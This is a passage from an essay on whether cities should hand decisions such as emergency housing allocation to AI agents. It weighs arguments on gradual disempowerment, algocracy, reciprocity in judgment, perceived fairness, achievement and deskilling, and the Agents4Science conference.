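A government needs its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and go along with its decisions. If it drew most of its revenue from AI companies, it could neglect them and still function. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on income from resources such as oil. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on the use of AI, makes the same comparison but exaggerates when it claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman give their citizens considerable benefits but little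 say, so they more closely match the thought experiment, in which the city serves applicants well and doesn't need to listen to them.

Many steps like automating a housing office could together disempower a society, even though one alone would not and each makes sense by itself. An opinion piece in Social Europe describes how reliable agents get more tools and longer assignments until humans have less effective control than their formal authority implies. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical end to this process, in which people keep their votes and official powers while the actual decisions are made elsewhere.

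The housing office is a small-scale example of how people have influence over an institution that depends on them. Caseworkers who see families sleeping in cars can complain to councillors, and the department has to take them seriously because it needs them at work the next day. After the council removes the caseworkers, only the refused families see what happens to them, and they have little time and no influence over the department.

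Critics reply that people can control institutions through votes, laws and property even if they aren't indispensable. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the income from AI will go to people, because they will own the capital even if nobody earns a wage, and that governments could tax any money AI systems did earn. *How to Count AIs* (2026) likewise argues that a state could tax and redistribute the assets of companies run by AI, and leaves other kinds of disempowerment to political remedies. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that handing decisions to AI systems could be very good if the systems really served human interests, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

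Defenders of the argument can answer that formal rights don't guarantee real power. For example, the British tax authority collects money in the King's name, but he has no say in how the government spends it. This example helps them less than it seems, because English kings lost their power through open conflict. Parliament's side executed one in 1649, and another fled in 1688. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises accounts of gradual decline for including the feedback that makes matters worse but leaving out protest, political conflict and other reactions that could slow or reverse the trend. The subpoenas and lawsuit that followed the July attack on Hugging Face are such reactions, although they concerned security failures, not a loss of political influence.

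But *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* concedes that economic and political power could end up with a small number of owners, executives and officials. It denies only that these people would lose their power too. It would make little difference to the mother of two whether a few owners or a set of AI systems had stopped needing her cooperation.

Norway had a stable democracy and reliable courts before it found oil, and its government still answers to voters. This suggests that votes, law and ownership can keep a state responsive when it has other sources of income, at least if they are strong beforehand. We don't know whether they would be enough in a state that needed almost nobody's work, because no such state has existed. The argument is a good reason to strengthen these institutions early, but a weaker reason to keep caseworkers in jobs that agents do better, since a council could also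 put pressure on the department by funding a tenants' union or an independent inspector.

### Rule by algorithm

A city may respond to its citizens and still lack the right to make decisions for them in a certain way. In *The threat of algocracy*, Danaher (2016) asks whether public decisions remain legitimate when institutions rely heavily on algorithms to make them. He focuses on how this reliance affects people's part in the decisions, rather than on the common worries about privacy.

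Danaher adapts David Estlund's argument against epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Estlund argued that even if some political decisions are better than others, and some people are better at finding them, being right doesn't by itself give those people authority over others, who may have reasonable grounds for rejecting their claim to expertise. Danaher replaces the experts with algorithms. He argues that people must be able to take part in and understand a public procedure for it to be legitimate. In his view, heavy reliance on algorithms reduces the opportunities for both, so it threatens legitimacy even if the decisions improve.

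He considers two responses. Resistance would limit the use of such systems, and accommodation would change people or their tools so that people could keep up. He doubts that either can succeed without endangering other things people value in public decisions. He concludes pessimistically that society may be building procedures that leave less and less room for human participation.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* objects that Danaher oversimplifies, and argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only because it leads to breaches of the government's duties to the public. The paper adds that these duties don't seem to bind algorithms as they bind human rulers, so the usual standards of legitimacy may not apply to algorithms.

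The thought experiment helps separate the two halves of Danaher's requirement. The perfected agents explain every result, so applicants can understand the procedure, and an objection based on opacity no longer applies. But applicants still can't take part in it. Even if duties don't bind algorithms, the city owes applicants fair treatment whether it uses a clerk or a program, because it bought the agents and acts through them.

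The remaining claim is that people must be able to take part in decisions that bind them. This is plausible for decisions about what the rules should be, but harder to defend for every application of a rule. Few people think a speeding fine is illegitimate because a camera measured the speed, provided that an elected body set the limit. If the council sets the housing criteria in public and must listen to applicants, among others, much of Danaher's concern is met before the agents apply them. But the criteria leave many cases open, and in those cases the agents still decide something that nobody voted on.

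### Judges who could be judged

The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson address these open cases in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). Much like the city, they assume that machines could one day judge as well as human judges. But they argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to judgement in turn, under the same procedures and with the same effects on their lives. A machine's judgements lack this reciprocity, however accurate they are, because a machine can't become a defendant as a juror can.

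A caseworker at the housing office who refuses a family knows that a fire or a divorce could leave her applying for housing too, whereas an assessor agent will never need a home.

Critics can object that decision-makers often have no realistic chance of exchanging roles with the people they decide about. A caseworker who owns her house outright is very unlikely to apply for emergency housing, and adult judges who sentence teenagers will never be teenagers again. The requirement seems too weak to matter if a remote possibility is enough to meet it, but many human judges fail it too if more than that is needed.

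The reply is that reciprocity depends partly on legal standing. The caseworker is subject to the same rules as the applicant, and this shapes how they can deal with each other even if she never needs a room. The city could also bring the two roles closer by paying former applicants to decide some cases. Reciprocity would then have some basis in practice, and the panel would include people who know what it is like to spend a night in a car.

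The argument has limits. Most people would accept a lottery for a true tie, although nobody can reverse roles with a lottery machine. Reciprocity matters most when someone has to decide what a vague criterion means for a particular person, and less when there is little to judge, such as whether the income on a payslip is above a fixed threshold. That would be a reason to send the mother's letter to a person, but not to send all 400 files.

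### How people rate decisions without people

Philosophers' intuitions about legitimacy may not match those of the people affected. In *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (2018), Min Kyung Lee asked participants to judge workplace decisions made by either a human manager or an algorithm. Participants considered both about equally fair for mechanical tasks, such as assigning work and scheduling shifts. But they rated the algorithm as less fair and less trustworthy for hiring and evaluating employees, which they thought required human skills.

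*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments on courts. Participants generally thought a procedure was fairer with a human judge than with an AI judge. The gap shrank, and in some comparisons disappeared, when the AI judge held a hearing and gave reasons that people could understand. The gap seemed to come more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from a feeling that only a person can understand the parties.

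These findings suggest that many people's objection to automated decisions is conditional. Opposition might fade if the city's agents became visibly accurate and heard every applicant. But the participants rated imagined cases, and a family that has just lost a room might react differently. The experiments are also several years old, and people have since become more used to AI.

More fundamentally, a process can feel fair without being legitimate. A human signature that has no effect on the decision may still raise approval ratings, and so may a friendly interview that only consults people, the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder. The surveys help the city predict complaints, but they don't address the objection from Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, who would oppose an AI judge even if everyone liked it.

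### Achievement and skill

The last argument concerns the people who make decisions rather than those who receive them. In *Automation, work and the achievement gap* (2021), John Danaher and the philosopher Sven Nyholm describe a positive counterpart to the responsibility gap, in which a machine does something valuable and there may be nobody who deserves credit for it.

They regard achievement as an important part of meaningful work. Roughly, a person's achievement is greater when the result is more valuable, when her own ability contributed more to it, and when she chose to put effort into it. Automation can produce the same result without her ability or effort. A caseworker who finds a room for a difficult family after a day of telephone calls has achieved something. If she presses a button and the agents find the same room, the family is just as well off, but she has little to be proud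 of.

A critic will say that the housing office exists for the families. If agents house more families, it would be perverse to keep the agents out so that caseworkers can feel accomplished. People can also find achievement elsewhere, in sport, music or bringing up children, and many jobs never offered much of it.

This objection is right about priorities, and it defeats the argument wherever human work makes applicants worse off. Its second part is less convincing, because work gives many adults most of their chances to do something difficult that others need, and a hobby doesn't always replace being needed. If several arrangements serve applicants equally well, the city has a reason to choose the one that leaves its staff with demanding work.

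The argument carries more practical weight for skills, because other people depend on them. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun to use AI in some colonoscopies. Before that, the doctors found at least one growth that can become cancerous in 28.4 percent of examinations. Once they were used to AI, the rate in examinations without it was 22.4 percent. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. Tong's (2026) review of research on human-AI collaboration, *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, also lists gradual deskilling among the causes of poor results in human-AI teams. The large analyses of performance can't settle how serious this is because, as Vaccaro and colleagues note, their estimates don't establish how collaboration affects learning or skill over time.

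A housing office loses skill as experienced caseworkers get out of practice and new ones never learn. The city then has nobody to allocate rooms when a supplier's service fails, and fewer people who could notice that the criteria no longer fit the families who apply. This last problem remains even in the thought experiment, because agents can accurately apply outdated criteria. Regular practice on real cases could preserve much of the skill without putting people back in charge of all 400.

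### A conference with AI authors and reviewers

Science offers a test of these ideas in a field where people value taking part for its own sake. In October 2025, James Zou of Stanford University and colleagues held Agents4Science, an online conference where AI systems were the papers' main authors and also reviewed them. People could be co-authors and had to disclose how much the AI had done. The organisers received more than 300 submissions and accepted 48.

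In one accepted project, Min Min Fong, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, and her team worked with AI on data about towed cars in San Francisco. They found that waiving towing fees helped low-income people keep their cars. According to Fong, the AI sped up the computing but kept giving the wrong start date for the fee waiver, an error she discovered by checking the original source. She thought humans still did the core scientific work. Risa Wechsler, a Stanford astrophysicist who helped judge submissions, found some of those she read technically correct but neither interesting nor important.

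Fong's team had an achievement by Danaher and Nyholm's standard. Although the first author was a machine, people chose a question that mattered to someone and used their own competence to correct a serious mistake. The label "AI author" was therefore a poor guide to who had participated, as "human in the loop" is in the housing official's case.

The weaknesses of these papers are a poor basis for a general argument because newer models have surpassed those of 2025. A year later, OpenAI announced its agents' proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. If AI systems got fewer dates wrong and produced more important results, the case that science needs people for accuracy would be weaker, but the question of what people get from taking part would remain. A mathematician can learn from reading a machine's proof without having proved the theorem herself.

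Reviewing papers is a clearer example of work that is valuable for more than its product. A researcher who reviews papers learns what counts as good evidence in her field, argues with colleagues about it, and over time helps to change the standard. If AI systems reviewed all papers, journals might get quicker and better verdicts, but young researchers would lose part of their training and the standards would develop without them. An AI reviewer could still check every paper first for wrong numbers and missing data, a task few reviewers would mind giving up.

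### The case for being spared

Much coordination is drudgery. People spend hours finding a time for a meeting, reminding colleagues about forms and copying figures from one system into another. Few would call this valuable participation, since people's reasons don't affect the outcome. As Tong recounts, the computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider hoped in 1960 that people would set goals, form hypotheses and evaluate results while computers did the routine work. Agents that organise the work among themselves could bring that division of labour much closer.

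Participation can also be a burden for the people it is supposed to help. The mother of two has an eviction notice and wants a room tonight, and a city that required her to attend a meeting first would be treating her badly. Poor people already spend a lot of time in queues and offices, and an agent that assembled her documents and dealt with the hostels would give her back some of that time. She needs a real opportunity to take part that she is free to decline.

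This view is largely right, and it fits the four arguments better than a demand to keep people everywhere. The arguments give reasons to involve people in setting the criteria, deciding cases where a vague criterion needs interpreting, and doing work that keeps scarce skills alive. None of them requires a person to copy addresses or sign a list that she can't judge.

The dull parts of a job are not always separate from the valuable ones. A caseworker who calls a family about a missing payslip may learn that the father has moved out, which no form covers. If an AI agent collects the payslip instead, the city saves ten minutes but may never learn that he left. An office can find out which chores provide such information only by asking the people who do them, before it gives the chores to agents.

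The other difficulty is who benefits from the time that automation saves. If the agents do work that used to take five caseworkers, the city could have those caseworkers visit hostels and work through the hardest cases, and it could pay former applicants to help revise the criteria. Or it could cut the five posts and lower its budget. The caseworkers would then lose their jobs, and the applicants would have no more say than before.
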